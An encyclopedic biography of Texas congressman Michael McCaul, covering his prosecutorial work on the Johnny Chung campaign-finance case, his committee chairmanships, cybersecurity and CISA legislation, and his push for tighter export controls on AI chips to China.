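# Michael McCaul: from federal prosecutor to chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee

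## Prosecutor, state official and candidate, to 2004

Michael McCaul is a Republican politician and former prosecutor who has represented Texas's 10th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2005. Born in Dallas in 1962, he earned a law degree from St. Mary's University in San Antonio in 1987 and, after some time in private practice, spent about a decade as a government lawyer. He has chaired the House Homeland Security and Foreign Affairs committees. He decided not to run again and will leave Congress when his eleventh term ends in January 2027.

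| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Federal prosecutor, Public Integrity Section, US Justice Department |
| 1999–2002 | Deputy attorney general of Texas, under John Cornyn |
| 2002 until his run for Congress | Chief of counterterrorism and national security, US Attorney's office, Western District of Texas |
| January 2005 – January 2027 | US Representative, Texas's 10th District |
| 109th Congress (2005–2007) | Chair, Homeland Security subcommittee on investigations |
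| 110th Congress (2007–2009) | Ranking member, Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats and cybersecurity |
| 2013–2019 | Chair, House Homeland Security Committee |
| 2019–2023 | Ranking member, House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| 2023 – January 2025 | Chair, House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Since January 2025 | Chairman emeritus, House Foreign Affairs Committee |

A House committee chair comes from the majority party, sets the committee's agenda, calls its hearings and can usually issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party, has a staff and a platform but does not control the agenda. "Chairman emeritus" is a courtesy title that carries no power over the committee.

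House Republicans also limit members to three two-year terms leading a committee, including years as ranking member. McCaul reached that limit at Homeland Security by January 2019. At Foreign Affairs, his party was in the minority for the first four of his six years, so he held the chair for only two.

### Public Integrity and the Johnny Chung case

In the 1990s McCaul worked in Washington for the Public Integrity Section, a unit of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The department created the section in 1976, according to its *Report to Congress on the Activities and Operations of the Public Integrity Section* for 1998. The section's lawyers prosecute public officials, elected or appointed, who take bribes or otherwise abuse their office. They also handle election crimes, including McCaul's best-known case.

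After the 1996 presidential election, the Democratic Party faced accusations that it had taken illegal donations, some from abroad. Attorney General Janet Reno set up a task force within the Public Integrity Section that December, according to the GAO's *Campaign Finance Task Force* (2000). One of the donors under investigation was Johnny Chung, a Taiwanese-born American who ran a fax-broadcasting business in Torrance, California. Chung had given more than $400,000 to Democratic candidates and causes between 1994 and 1996 and had visited the White House about 50 times.

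Short accounts of McCaul's career tend to get the conviction wrong. The Washington Times (2022), for example, wrote that he helped convict Chung of funneling money from Chinese military intelligence into the Clinton campaign. The actual charges, which prosecutors filed on March 5, 1998, appear in the Justice Department's *Criminal Information Filed Against Johnny Chung* (1998):

- Illegal donations of at least $20,000 to the Clinton-Gore campaign, for a fundraiser in Los Angeles on September 21, 1995. Chung brought about 20 guests at $1,000 each, the most one person could legally give. An employee recruited straw donors, who wrote checks in their own names, and Chung paid them back in cash.
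- Illegal donations of $8,000 to Senator John Kerry's re-election campaign, through four guests at a Beverly Hills event on September 9, 1996.
- Tax evasion, for reporting a taxable income of $14,236 for 1995 when he had earned far more.
- Bank fraud, over a $157,500 loan on his house. The application gave his wife a job she did not have.

None of the charges concerned Chinese money. The Clinton-Gore donations came eleven months before Chung received any money from Chinese intelligence, so that money cannot have funded them. Chung made the Kerry donations less than four weeks after the money arrived, but the department described the $8,000 used for them as his own.

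Chung pleaded guilty in March 1998 and agreed to cooperate, the first major figure in the scandal to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic Fund-Raiser to Cooperate, Plead Guilty*. He faced up to 37 years in prison and $1.45 million in fines. CBS News' *Chung Sentenced To Probation*, an Associated Press story, reports that he got five years' probation and 3,000 hours of community service, and that a government prosecutor supported leniency. The Justice Department dates the sentence to December 14, 1998. A newspaper timeline gives the 15th, but the AP story places it on Monday, which was the 14th. The judge, Manuel Real, had postponed sentencing twice. The Los Angeles Times' *Sentencing Delayed for Democratic Fund-Raiser Chung* quotes him as suspecting that Chung was "going into the tank for someone else."

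Chung's cooperation revealed the Chinese money. He testified about it under oath on May 11, 1999, at a House Committee on Government Reform hearing published as *Johnny Chung* (1999). He said that a business partner, Liu Chaoying, took him to dinner in Hong Kong on August 11, 1996. Liu was a lieutenant colonel in the Chinese army and an executive of a state aerospace company. At dinner, a man using a false name told Chung that he hoped Clinton would be re-elected and that he would give Chung $300,000 for the president and the Democratic Party. Liu later told Chung that the man was General Ji Shengde, the head of Chinese military intelligence. The money arrived on August 14.

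Very little of the $300,000 seems to have reached the Democrats. Chung gave the Democratic National Committee $35,000 in the following weeks, under 12% of the total. He testified that he never meant to pass the $300,000 on, and that he spent it mostly on himself and on helping the general's son, a student in Los Angeles. It is hard to tell how much of the $35,000 came from Liu, because Chung mixed funds from several sources, and another Chinese business contact wired $200,000 into the same Hong Kong account two days after Liu's transfer. The party later returned all $366,000 that Chung had given it.

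Chung's credibility was a partisan question at the time. Henry Waxman, the committee's ranking Democrat, cited false accusations and inconsistent statements in Chung's past and declined to presume either that he was truthful or that he was lying. China denied everything. But the payment is well documented. Bank records that committee staff presented at the hearing identify Liu as the sender and show that the account held about $150 before the deposit. Chung's passport stamps fit his story, and he said that he had picked Ji out of a set of FBI photographs. The public evidence for Ji's instructions, however, is mainly Chung's own account.

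Only one press report from the time describes McCaul's own part in the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Testimony Links Top China Official, Funds for Clinton* (April 1999) reported that in March 1997, a year before the plea, Chung signed a letter giving "federal prosecutor Michael McCaul" authority to obtain all his Hong Kong bank records. The newspaper's sources said those records confirmed key parts of Chung's story. This was arguably the most important contribution to the case, given how much of it rests on the bank trail.

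McCaul has since described a larger role and a larger sum. He told Fox News in 2023, in an interview excerpted in a House Foreign Affairs Committee *ICYMI* press release, "I was the lead prosecutor on the Johnny Chung Case," and added that he had proved the Chinese link was real. He may well have been the lead prosecutor; the 1997 letter is consistent with that but doesn't establish it. "Proved" is too strong, because prosecutors never charged Chung with the Chinese link and so never had to prove it.

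The sums in his version are further off. In early 2020 he told the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that the Chinese gave Chung "about $360,000," and that Chung paid off his mortgage and the rest went to the Clinton campaign. The speech is in another House Foreign Affairs Committee *ICYMI*. The deposit was $300,000, and the documented donation was $35,000, which went to the party committee rather than the campaign. Chung gave the party $366,000 over three years, so McCaul may have confused that total with the deposit. His central claim, that China's intelligence chief offered money to help re-elect Clinton, matches what Chung said under oath. McCaul called the case his "first taste of China," and he regularly opened his later arguments about Chinese technology theft with it.

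### Austin and the counterterrorism post

McCaul then returned to Texas to work for John Cornyn, the state's new attorney general and later a US senator. He held the job from 1999 to 2002, according to Mencio and Villaseñor's (2022) profile for St. Mary's University. Some biographies say he started in 1998, which can't be right because Cornyn was elected that November and took office in January 1999.

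McCaul was one of several deputies. The Austin Chronicle's *Meet the New Boss* (January 1999), a report on Cornyn's incoming team, names Shane Phelps as deputy for criminal justice, so McCaul either succeeded Phelps or held another deputy post.

McCaul returned to federal work soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as chief of counterterrorism and national security in the US Attorney's office for the Western District of Texas. The district includes Austin, San Antonio, El Paso and a long stretch of the Mexican border. His House office's *Biography* says he also led the Joint Terrorism Task Force there. Such task forces bring FBI agents together with other federal agencies and with state and local police to investigate terrorism.

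McCaul ran one section of the US Attorney's office for the Western District. The US Attorney, a presidential appointee who runs the whole district office, was Johnny Sutton, whom George W. Bush nominated in October 2001. Some reports, including Roll Call's *McCaul's Victory Highlights Texas Runoff Results*, call McCaul a US Attorney, but he never held that post.

### The 2004 race

In 2003 the Republican-controlled Texas legislature redrew the state's congressional map. The old 10th District was an Austin seat held by a Democrat, Lloyd Doggett. The new one stretched from part of Austin through rural counties to the Houston suburbs. It was so Republican that no Democrat filed to run, which meant the winner of the Republican primary would go to Congress.

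Eight candidates ran in the March 9 primary, according to the Texas Tribune's *2004 Primary Elections*. Ben Streusand, a Houston businessman, came first with 9,364 votes (28.15%), McCaul second with 7,953 (23.91%) and John Devine third with 7,096 (21.34%). Texas holds a runoff between the top two when nobody gets a majority, so McCaul advanced, 857 votes ahead of Devine.

Five weeks later he won easily, with 15,081 votes to Streusand's 8,800 (63.15% to 36.85%), according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2004). Turnout fell by more than a quarter between the two rounds, but McCaul nearly doubled his vote, while Streusand received 564 fewer votes than before. McCaul took 73% in Travis County, which includes Austin, and carried Harris County, Streusand's Houston base, with 52%.

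Money doesn't explain it. McCaul put in $1.5 million of his own, most of it from a line of credit on his half of the family home, while Streusand lent his campaign $3 million, according to Roll Call's *Ex-Prosecutor Headed to 109th Congress*. (The paper's other runoff story has McCaul at nearly $2 million, but that figure is for what he spent.)

Roll Call gave much of the credit to McCaul's backers. Governor Rick Perry, Senators Cornyn and Kay Bailey Hutchison and former Senator Phil Gramm supported him, and former President George H.W. Bush held a fundraiser for him in Houston. Streusand's campaign alleged that they backed McCaul as a favor to his father-in-law, Lowry Mays, the chief executive of the radio company Clear Channel Communications.

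The newspaper reported that charge without supporting evidence, and it is hard to test. Cornyn, at least, had an obvious reason of his own, because he had employed McCaul for about three years. For the others, either a powerful father-in-law or a good résumé would have produced much the same list of names, and both could have helped.

The Austin Monitor's *Endorsements spell victory for McCaul*, published the next day, gave other explanations. It attributed the endorsements to his years of public service and said Streusand's expensive negative campaign had not worked. Streusand had called McCaul insufficiently conservative and tried to tie him to Democratic administrations. McCaul had worked in the Justice Department under Clinton, though he spent part of that time investigating one of Clinton's donors. Dave Phillips, who had finished fourth in the primary with 13% of the vote, also supported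 McCaul. The totals can't show where the eliminated candidates' voters went, but because Streusand's own vote shrank, many of them must have voted for McCaul or stayed home.

In November McCaul won 78.6% of the vote against a Libertarian and a write-in candidate, the University of Texas mathematician Lorenzo Sadun. He has won every election since. His narrowest wins were against the Democrat Mike Siegel, by 51.1% to 46.8% in 2018 and 52.5% to 45.3% in 2020. After Texas redrew its districts again in 2021, he won with more than 63% in both 2022 and 2024.

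## Chairing Homeland Security, 2013–2019

In his first eight years in Congress, McCaul worked mostly on the Mexican border and computer security, which he later made priorities as chair. He wrote *A Line in the Sand*, a report on threats at the southwest border. He updated it in late 2012 with warnings about gang violence and the influence of Iran and Hezbollah in Latin America, according to The Texas Tribune's *McCaul Named Chair Homeland Security Committee* (2012). In 2008 he co-chaired a commission that worked with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to prepare cybersecurity recommendations for the next president.

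McCaul narrowly won the chair in November 2012, after the party's six-year limit forced Peter King of New York to give it up. The Republican Steering Committee chose between McCaul, Mike Rogers of Alabama and Candice Miller of Michigan, and most insiders expected Rogers or Miller to win. The first three ballots were three-way ties at 10 votes each, according to Roll Call's *Vote for Homeland Gavel Was Closest in Memory for Some Lawmakers* (2012). The fourth eliminated Miller, the next four were 15–15 ties, and on the ninth at least one member switched to McCaul. He credited his win to his years as a counterterrorism prosecutor and told Roll Call that cybersecurity would be the committee's biggest area of legislation.

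### The Boston Marathon inquiry

On April 15, 2013, two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, set off two homemade bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring about 260. Russia's security service had warned the FBI about Tamerlan two years earlier, so McCaul's committee investigated what federal agencies had known about him and how they had responded.

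The committee published its findings in March 2014. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Boston* (2014) describes a series of missed chances:

- **March to June 2011.** The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force in Boston checked government databases, interviewed Tamerlan and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed its assessment. A customs officer on the task force placed an alert in TECS, a customs database, asking for notice of any foreign travel and for extra screening.
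- **January 2012.** Three days before Tamerlan flew to Russia, the system notified that same officer, who opened the message. No record shows whether the officer told the FBI agent who had led the assessment. Customs officers at the New York airport never looked at the file.
- **July 2012.** The system sent another notice when he came back, again with no record that it went any further. A second alert, which the CIA had placed, told officers to detain him, but it had his surname misspelled and his birth year wrong, so it produced no match. The FBI had the correct details and had not passed them on.

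The committee also found a gap in information sharing between federal and local agencies. Edward Davis, the Boston police commissioner, testified that the FBI never told his department about the 2011 assessment, even though Boston officers served on the task force. Under their agreements with the FBI, those officers needed a supervisor's approval to share task force information with their own department. The FBI's deputy director admitted that some of them had been led to treat this requirement as a ban on sharing.

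Davis also said that his department might not have done anything differently if it had known. The ACLU of Massachusetts emphasized this in Privacy SOS's *House report on marathon attacks reaches dangerous conclusions based on inaccurate information*. It argued that the FBI had failed to act on information it already held, and that wider access to its files would not fix that. It also faulted the committee for largely ignoring an unsolved triple murder in September 2011, whose victims included a friend of Tamerlan's.

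The criticism is largely right about the 2012 travel alerts, which did reach the task force, but it goes too far in saying that the officer did nothing with them. The committee thought the officer had probably passed them on by word of mouth, but it couldn't confirm this.

Nobody has established that better information sharing would have stopped the attack, and the committee called the question unanswerable. According to AFCEA's *Boston Marathon Bombing Lessons Learned*, another review, presented to a Senate committee in 2014, concluded that the agencies might not have prevented the attack even if they had made no mistakes.

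For several months the FBI refused most of the committee's requests, calling them "non-oversight activities" in one letter. It began to cooperate in the fall of 2013. In January 2014, McCaul traveled to Russia with William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat. Republican staff wrote the report, but Keating also signed it. McCaul's later Afghanistan inquiry was less bipartisan.

The report made seven recommendations. The committee wanted the FBI to share more information with local police and to rewrite the task force agreements. It wanted customs to screen more departing travelers and to keep a written record of who received each alert. It also wanted agencies to correct each other's watch list entries. The last two recommendations were broader and called for better public awareness campaigns and an end to what the committee called the "case closed" mentality.

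Much of this was under way before the report came out. In May 2013 customs told its task force officers to email the FBI case agent about any such travel, and it also ordered a review of every alert on a departing passenger. By November the FBI had reworded its agreements to state that the approval rule should not discourage sharing. The report can't have caused these changes, though the committee's hearings and letters may have helped.

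In April 2015 McCaul and Keating released a follow-up. By then the task forces were regularly briefing state and local agencies on open terrorism cases, according to Metro's *Report feds needed fingerprints to ID marathon bombers*. McCaul said there had been progress on all of the committee's own recommendations, but the committee still found that information sharing in the field depended too much on personal relationships, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

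### How the department got a cybersecurity agency

When McCaul became chair, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already ran a center that exchanged warnings about cyberattacks with companies and other agencies. Congress had never written the center into law, and members disagreed about how much power the department should have. Companies feared new regulations and lawsuits. Privacy groups wanted to keep Americans' data away from the military and the National Security Agency (NSA), especially after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance.

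McCaul introduced H.R. 3696 in December 2013 with the Republican Patrick Meehan and two Democrats, Bennie Thompson and Yvette Clarke. It made DHS the main civilian point of contact for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and pipelines. The department could share threat information with them and help them after an attack, but only at their request. McCaul said he and his colleagues had held more than 300 meetings on the bill, and both camps gained a lot from it.

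For businesses, McCaul's bill would have ruled out new regulatory authority and extended the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits over approved security technology after an act of terrorism. The same limits would have applied after a serious cyberattack, whoever was behind it. For privacy groups, the bill put a civilian agency in charge and added no new exceptions to the privacy laws. The American Civil Liberties Union wrote that the bill's sharing provisions "do not undermine current privacy laws," in a letter that McCaul placed in the Congressional Record's *National Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection Act of 2014* (2014).

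The House passed the bill by voice vote on July 28, 2014, but without some of its most important language. Clarke complained during the debate that the committee had had to drop provisions giving DHS clearer authority to respond to breaches of other federal agencies' networks. She said that another committee's chairman had opposed them and that the bill could get a floor vote only if they were removed.

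The bill that became law in 2014 was the Senate's, S. 2519, by Tom Carper and Tom Coburn. The Senate passed it on December 10, the House followed by voice vote the next day, and President Obama signed it on December 18. The law formally established the existing center as the federal "civilian interface" for sharing cyber threat information and required federal agencies to tell Congress about data breaches within 30 days of discovering them. It also kept the ban on new regulation of companies and left them free to refuse the department's help or ignore its advice.

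In his floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Cybersecurity Protection Act of 2014* (2014), McCaul called the act "the most significant cybersecurity legislation ever passed by the Congress." That seems to overstate its effect, since the text mostly authorized what the center was already doing. He also promised companies a "safe harbor" for sharing information, but the act contains no liability protection. Coburn more accurately said, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *President Signs Critical Cyber Security Bills into Law*, that the law set the stage for such protection later.

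Obama signed three other bills with cybersecurity provisions on the same day. One of them, also by Carper and Coburn, gave DHS the power to issue binding security orders to civilian agencies. It included some of what McCaul's committee had given up in July and was arguably a bigger change than anything in S. 2519.

Companies still worried that customers or competitors would sue them if they shared data about a cyberattack. In April 2015 the House voted 355–63 for a McCaul bill to protect them from such suits, and it also passed a rival bill from the Intelligence Committee. The Senate passed its own version in October. Negotiators merged the three into the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which largely followed the Senate's text, according to PBS's *Massive year end spending bill includes Cybersecurity Act* (2015).

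Under the law, companies can share threat data through a DHS portal and can't be sued for doing so. McCaul said he was pleased that DHS was the "sole portal" and that the military and NSA were barred from running one, Nextgov reported in *Congress passes $1.1T spending bill* (2015). "Sole" is slightly too strong because the president can add another portal, possibly at the FBI, as the law firm Hunton explained in *U.S. Congress Releases Compromise Bill on Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015). PBS noted that the president can do this only if DHS can't do the job and another portal is necessary.

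The process used to pass the act was controversial. Leaders put it inside a 2,009-page, $1.1 trillion spending bill and released the text on a Wednesday. Congress passed the bill that Friday, and Obama signed it the same day. Two Republicans and two Democrats, among them Justin Amash and Zoe Lofgren, had protested to their colleagues that "we cannot cast such a consequential vote with no input," according to Nextgov's *Cyber to hitch a ride on must-pass spending bill* (2015). McCaul had said he would accept the spending bill if it was the best way to get the measure to the president.

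Privacy advocates won some safeguards. Companies must remove irrelevant personal information before sharing data, and DHS must then check for it again, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Key Intel Bills Added to Omnibus Legislation* (2015). But the advocates lost on how the government may use the data. Reason (2015), a libertarian magazine, objected that the permitted uses included law enforcement unrelated to cybersecurity, and the final list does cover crimes such as identity theft. The ACLU, which had praised H.R. 3696 for leaving privacy law alone, opposed this law. It lapsed in the fall of 2025 under its ten-year limit, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension.

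The department's cyber staff still worked in a headquarters office called the National Protection and Programs Directorate, a name that didn't mention cybersecurity. McCaul introduced a bill in 2016 to make the office a full agency, but it never reached the House floor. He tried again in July 2017 with H.R. 3359. The House passed it by voice vote that December, the Senate approved an amended version in October 2018, and President Trump signed it on November 16.

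The act turned the directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with its own director and the same standing in the department as other operating agencies. It gave the agency no new regulatory or enforcement powers, and one clause explicitly ruled them out. Another clause protected the existing authority of other departments. Those limits probably explain why neither business nor privacy groups opposed the act strongly.

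McCaul has a good claim to have created CISA as an organization, but a much weaker claim to have created its powers. Its authority to give orders to other agencies comes from Carper and Coburn's 2014 law, and Congress decided only in 2022 to make infrastructure companies report serious attacks.

### Border, refugees and the travel ban

McCaul's work on immigration was much more partisan, though 47 Democrats voted for his best-known bill on the subject, the American Security Against Foreign Enemies Act. The House passed it 289–137 on November 19, 2015, six days after the terrorist attacks in Paris. The bill would have required the secretary of homeland security, the FBI director and the director of national intelligence to certify to Congress that each refugee from Syria or Iraq was not a security threat before that person could enter the country.

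McCaul relied on FBI Director James Comey's testimony to his committee a month earlier. Comey had said that the government could check Syrians only against the information it had, and that it had little on many of them. The White House replied that refugees already faced lengthy screening and that the bill would add impractical requirements without making anyone safer. Both points have some force. Better checks would not have filled the gap that Comey described, and three top officials were unlikely to vouch personally for thousands of strangers, so the bill would probably have stopped most admissions from the two countries. Obama threatened a veto, but the bill failed in the Senate in January 2016, when it got 55 of the 60 votes it needed to advance.

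McCaul wrote a 2018 immigration bill with Bob Goodlatte, the chair of the Judiciary Committee, and two other Republicans, Raúl Labrador and Martha McSally. It would have authorized a border wall, cut legal immigration and made employers check every new hire's legal right to work. Immigrants in the DACA program, who had come to the country illegally as children, would have received renewable three-year permits but no new path to citizenship. The House rejected the bill 193–231 on June 21, 2018, with no Democrats in favor and 41 Republicans against. Moderates thought it too harsh on DACA recipients, and some farm-state members disliked the hiring checks.

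McCaul's part in Trump's travel ban is less clear. On January 27, 2017, Trump suspended entry for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. The next day Rudolph Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, told Fox News that Trump had first called it a "Muslim ban" and had asked him for a way to do it legally. Giuliani said he had assembled a group including McCaul, King and former attorney general Michael Mukasey, and that they had based the policy on danger instead of religion.

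McCaul acknowledged working with Giuliani and Mukasey on a memo for Trump during the 2016 campaign. But he said it was meant to talk Trump out of a ban on Muslims, which he considered unconstitutional, and that he had not helped draft the order. His account is mostly consistent with that of Giuliani, who also described a move away from religion. Neither account establishes how much of the memo ended up in the order.

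McCaul praised the order on the day Trump signed it. Within days, after officials detained travelers at airports, including some with valid visas, he said that it needed adjustments and that the White House should have coordinated with Congress and the agencies involved.

### Childhood cancer laws

McCaul founded the Congressional Childhood Cancer Caucus early in his House career, and some of his most durable legislation came from that work. Under the Creating Hope Act, a company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease gets a voucher for a faster federal review of another drug. It can use the voucher or sell it, sometimes for $100 million or more. His office's *Biography of Congressman Michael McCaul* dates the law to October 2012, but Obama signed it that July as part of a larger drug bill. The vouchers' effectiveness is disputed. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported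 in 2020 that the few available studies had found little or no effect on drug development. The STAR Act, signed in June 2018, expanded research on childhood cancer and on survivors' later health problems. The voucher program lapsed in December 2024. McCaul's Give Kids a Chance Act, which renewed it and expanded pediatric testing of cancer drug combinations, passed the House in late 2025, stalled in the Senate, and became law in February 2026 as part of a government funding package.

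## China, semiconductors and export controls, 2019–2026

McCaul became the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2019 and soon made China one of his main subjects. The committee oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces most US export controls. Under these rules, companies can sell certain goods and technology abroad only with a government license, or not at all.

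BIS regulates exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter first works out whether a sale needs a license, based on the product, the country, the buyer and the intended use. If it needs one, the exporter applies to BIS, which normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions, refuse it or return the application without a decision. Sales to buyers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, require a license for many goods that others in the same country can get without one.

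U.S. export controls have covered the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The same chips can train chatbots or systems for weapons, hacking or mass surveillance, and an export officer can't tell from the chip which use the buyer intends. As committee chair, McCaul supported the controls but wanted them tighter. When chip executives came to Washington in 2023 to argue for weaker controls, he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* that the White House had to put security ahead of commercial interests.

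### The China Task Force and the CHIPS Act

In May 2020 Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, named McCaul to chair a 15-member China Task Force, which Democrats declined to join. That September the task force published a report with more than 400 recommendations, on subjects from medical supplies to military spending. By its own count, nearly two-thirds of the bills it endorsed had support from both parties.

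In June 2020 McCaul and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act. It offered companies a 40% tax credit for building and equipping chip factories in the United States, and $10 billion to match state and local incentives. McCaul's former boss John Cornyn introduced the Senate version with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Supporters pointed out that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 37% in 1990 to about 12%, and that Taiwan, which China claims, made nearly all of the most advanced chips.

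Congress created a grant program for chip factories in the annual defense law in January 2021 but did not fund it. In February 2022 House Democrats passed a much larger bill with about $52 billion for chips, which McCaul and nearly every other Republican opposed. The Senate passed a smaller version in July. Republican leaders urged House members to reject it because Senate Democrats had just agreed on a separate climate and tax bill. McCaul was one of 24 House Republicans who voted for the chips bill, which passed 243–187.

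The resulting CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories, and created a 25% tax credit. Samsung later won up to $4.7 billion for its plants in Central Texas. As one of the program's four original sponsors, McCaul has a good claim to credit for it, though the final law differed a lot from his bill. In March 2025, Trump asked Congress to get rid of the law. McCaul told The Texas Tribune later that year that it showed what the two parties could do together.

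### The review of BIS

The CHIPS Act paid companies to build factories in the United States, but BIS decided what they could sell to China, and McCaul thought the bureau approved too many licenses. In October 2021 the committee released licensing data he had sought on two Chinese companies on the Entity List, the telecom firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's.

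These figures are the values companies were allowed to ship, and actual sales may have been much lower. The period covered the end of Trump's first term and the start of Biden's, when the new administration was still largely applying licensing policies it had inherited.

A 2024 House floor speech, published on GovInfo, stated the committee's conclusion more strongly, saying that BIS "rarely, if ever, denied a license," even for Huawei and SMIC. In the 2021 data, BIS approved more than 90% of the applications for SMIC but only 69% of those for Huawei. The other 31% were not necessarily denied, because BIS often returns applications without a decision. The speech may therefore be literally right about denials, but it omits that many Huawei applications did not succeed.

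As chair, McCaul ordered a broader review, which the committee published in December 2023. It concluded that BIS gave too much weight to commercial interests and could not reliably check what Chinese buyers did with American technology. Beijing restricts visits by US inspectors, so the bureau often had little evidence beyond the buyer's word. The report recommended that officials refuse sensitive exports to China by default and that the security agencies have more influence over these decisions.

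BIS officials replied that those agencies already took part in licensing decisions, and that a bureau captured by industry would hardly have issued the October 2022 chip rules. The bureau had a budget of only about $190 million a year to police a huge volume of trade, which probably explains some of the weak enforcement the committee found.

The review helped make the case for more disclosure. The bill in that 2024 floor speech would have required the Commerce Department to report to Congress every 90 days. A law enacted in August 2025 requires yearly reports on inspections abroad and on license applications involving companies on export-control lists, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

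### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act with John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. They wanted to close a gap in export controls on AI systems. According to a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary, BIS could stop the sale of an advanced chip to China but had no clear legal authority to stop the sale of an AI system trained on it.

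The bill would have let BIS require licenses to export certain AI systems and regulate what Americans do with such systems abroad. For example, BIS could have made US companies run security checks before working with a lab linked to the Chinese military. The bill would not have required BIS to use either power. Supporters presented this discretion as a safeguard against needless harm to American companies, while some defenders of open-source AI worried that BIS could use such a broad power to restrict models that anyone can download.

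The committee approved the bill 43–3 that month. The full House never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The summary's warning that BIS would have "no way" to respond without the bill now looks too strong. In January 2025, the Biden administration used its existing powers to require licenses for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it took effect, so no court tested whether BIS had the authority, a question the ENFORCE Act would have settled.

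In a CBS interview broadcast on December 6, 2026, McCaul said the bill would have stopped much of the conduct behind the current dispute over Nvidia chips but had not passed the Senate as part of the annual defense bill, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). If he meant the 2024 bill, his claim about its effect is doubtful because BIS could already restrict the chips, as his own committee's summary noted.

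### Beijing's sanctions and the TikTok law

McCaul led a congressional delegation to Taiwan in April 2023 and met its president, Tsai Ing-wen. On April 13 China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on him for what it called repeated interference in China's internal affairs. The sanctions froze any property he had in China, barred Chinese people and organizations from dealing with him, and banned him from the country. McCaul called them a badge of honor. He returned to Taiwan in 2024 to meet Tsai's successor, Lai Ching-te.

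He was also an early supporter of action against TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. His first bill would have made it easier for the president to ban the app. The committee approved it 24–16 in March 2023 with no Democratic votes. Democrats said McCaul had rushed the bill and written it too broadly, and civil liberties groups objected on free speech grounds.

The bill that succeeded came from Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Krishnamoorthi. It gave ByteDance a deadline to sell TikTok or see it banned from US app stores. The House passed it in March 2024. McCaul then included a revised version with a longer deadline in a national security bill he sponsored, which became law that April as part of a foreign aid package. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it, and a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese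 investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026.

### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

By 2025 McCaul's main opponent on export controls was President Trump, a fellow Republican. In April the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the export limits. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to license sales by Nvidia and its rival AMD if the companies gave the government 15% of the revenue.

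McCaul told The Texas Tribune that this had "the optics of selling our national security" and was a dangerous path. Some lawyers questioned whether it was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars fees for license applications. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, for a 25% share.

The administration and Nvidia had two main arguments for selling chips to China. The first, made by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was that Chinese developers who built on American chips and software would find it hard to switch to others, while a ban would give Huawei a protected market. The second was that sales in China help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.

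The research argument seems the weaker of the two. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 ban, but the company's total revenue kept setting records after its advanced chip sales there had mostly stopped.

Whether chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology is harder to judge. Huawei benefits when American chips are unavailable. But after the August deal, Chinese regulators discouraged local companies from buying the H20, which suggests that Beijing intends to reduce its reliance on Nvidia whatever Washington allows. Imported chips would still help Chinese labs in the meantime. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors strict controls, cites an estimate by former US official Chris McGuire that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's.

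Smuggling complicates the arguments both for and against the controls. In March 2026, according to FDD Action, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging a scheme to smuggle more than $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The scale of the scheme suggests that the controls deny China something valuable, but also that they fail to stop many chips from getting through.

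Brian Mast of Florida, McCaul's successor as chair, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in response to these sales. McCaul cosponsored the bill and defended it when the committee took it up in January 2026. The bill would write into law a license requirement for exporting certain high-performance chips to China and other countries of concern. It would also give Congress 30 days to review such licenses and try to block them, much as it can with major arms sales. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, also cosponsored the bill.

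The committee approved the bill on January 21, according to the Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). It does not appear to have become law. Even if it did, the president could probably veto an attempt to block a chip sale, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

### H.R. 8284 and the "presumption of denial"

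McCaul introduced his own licensing bill, H.R. 8284, on April 15, 2026. A week later it went to markup, where a committee debates, amends and votes on a bill. It was part of a bipartisan package of export control bills. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted that the White House and industry would object to the measures.

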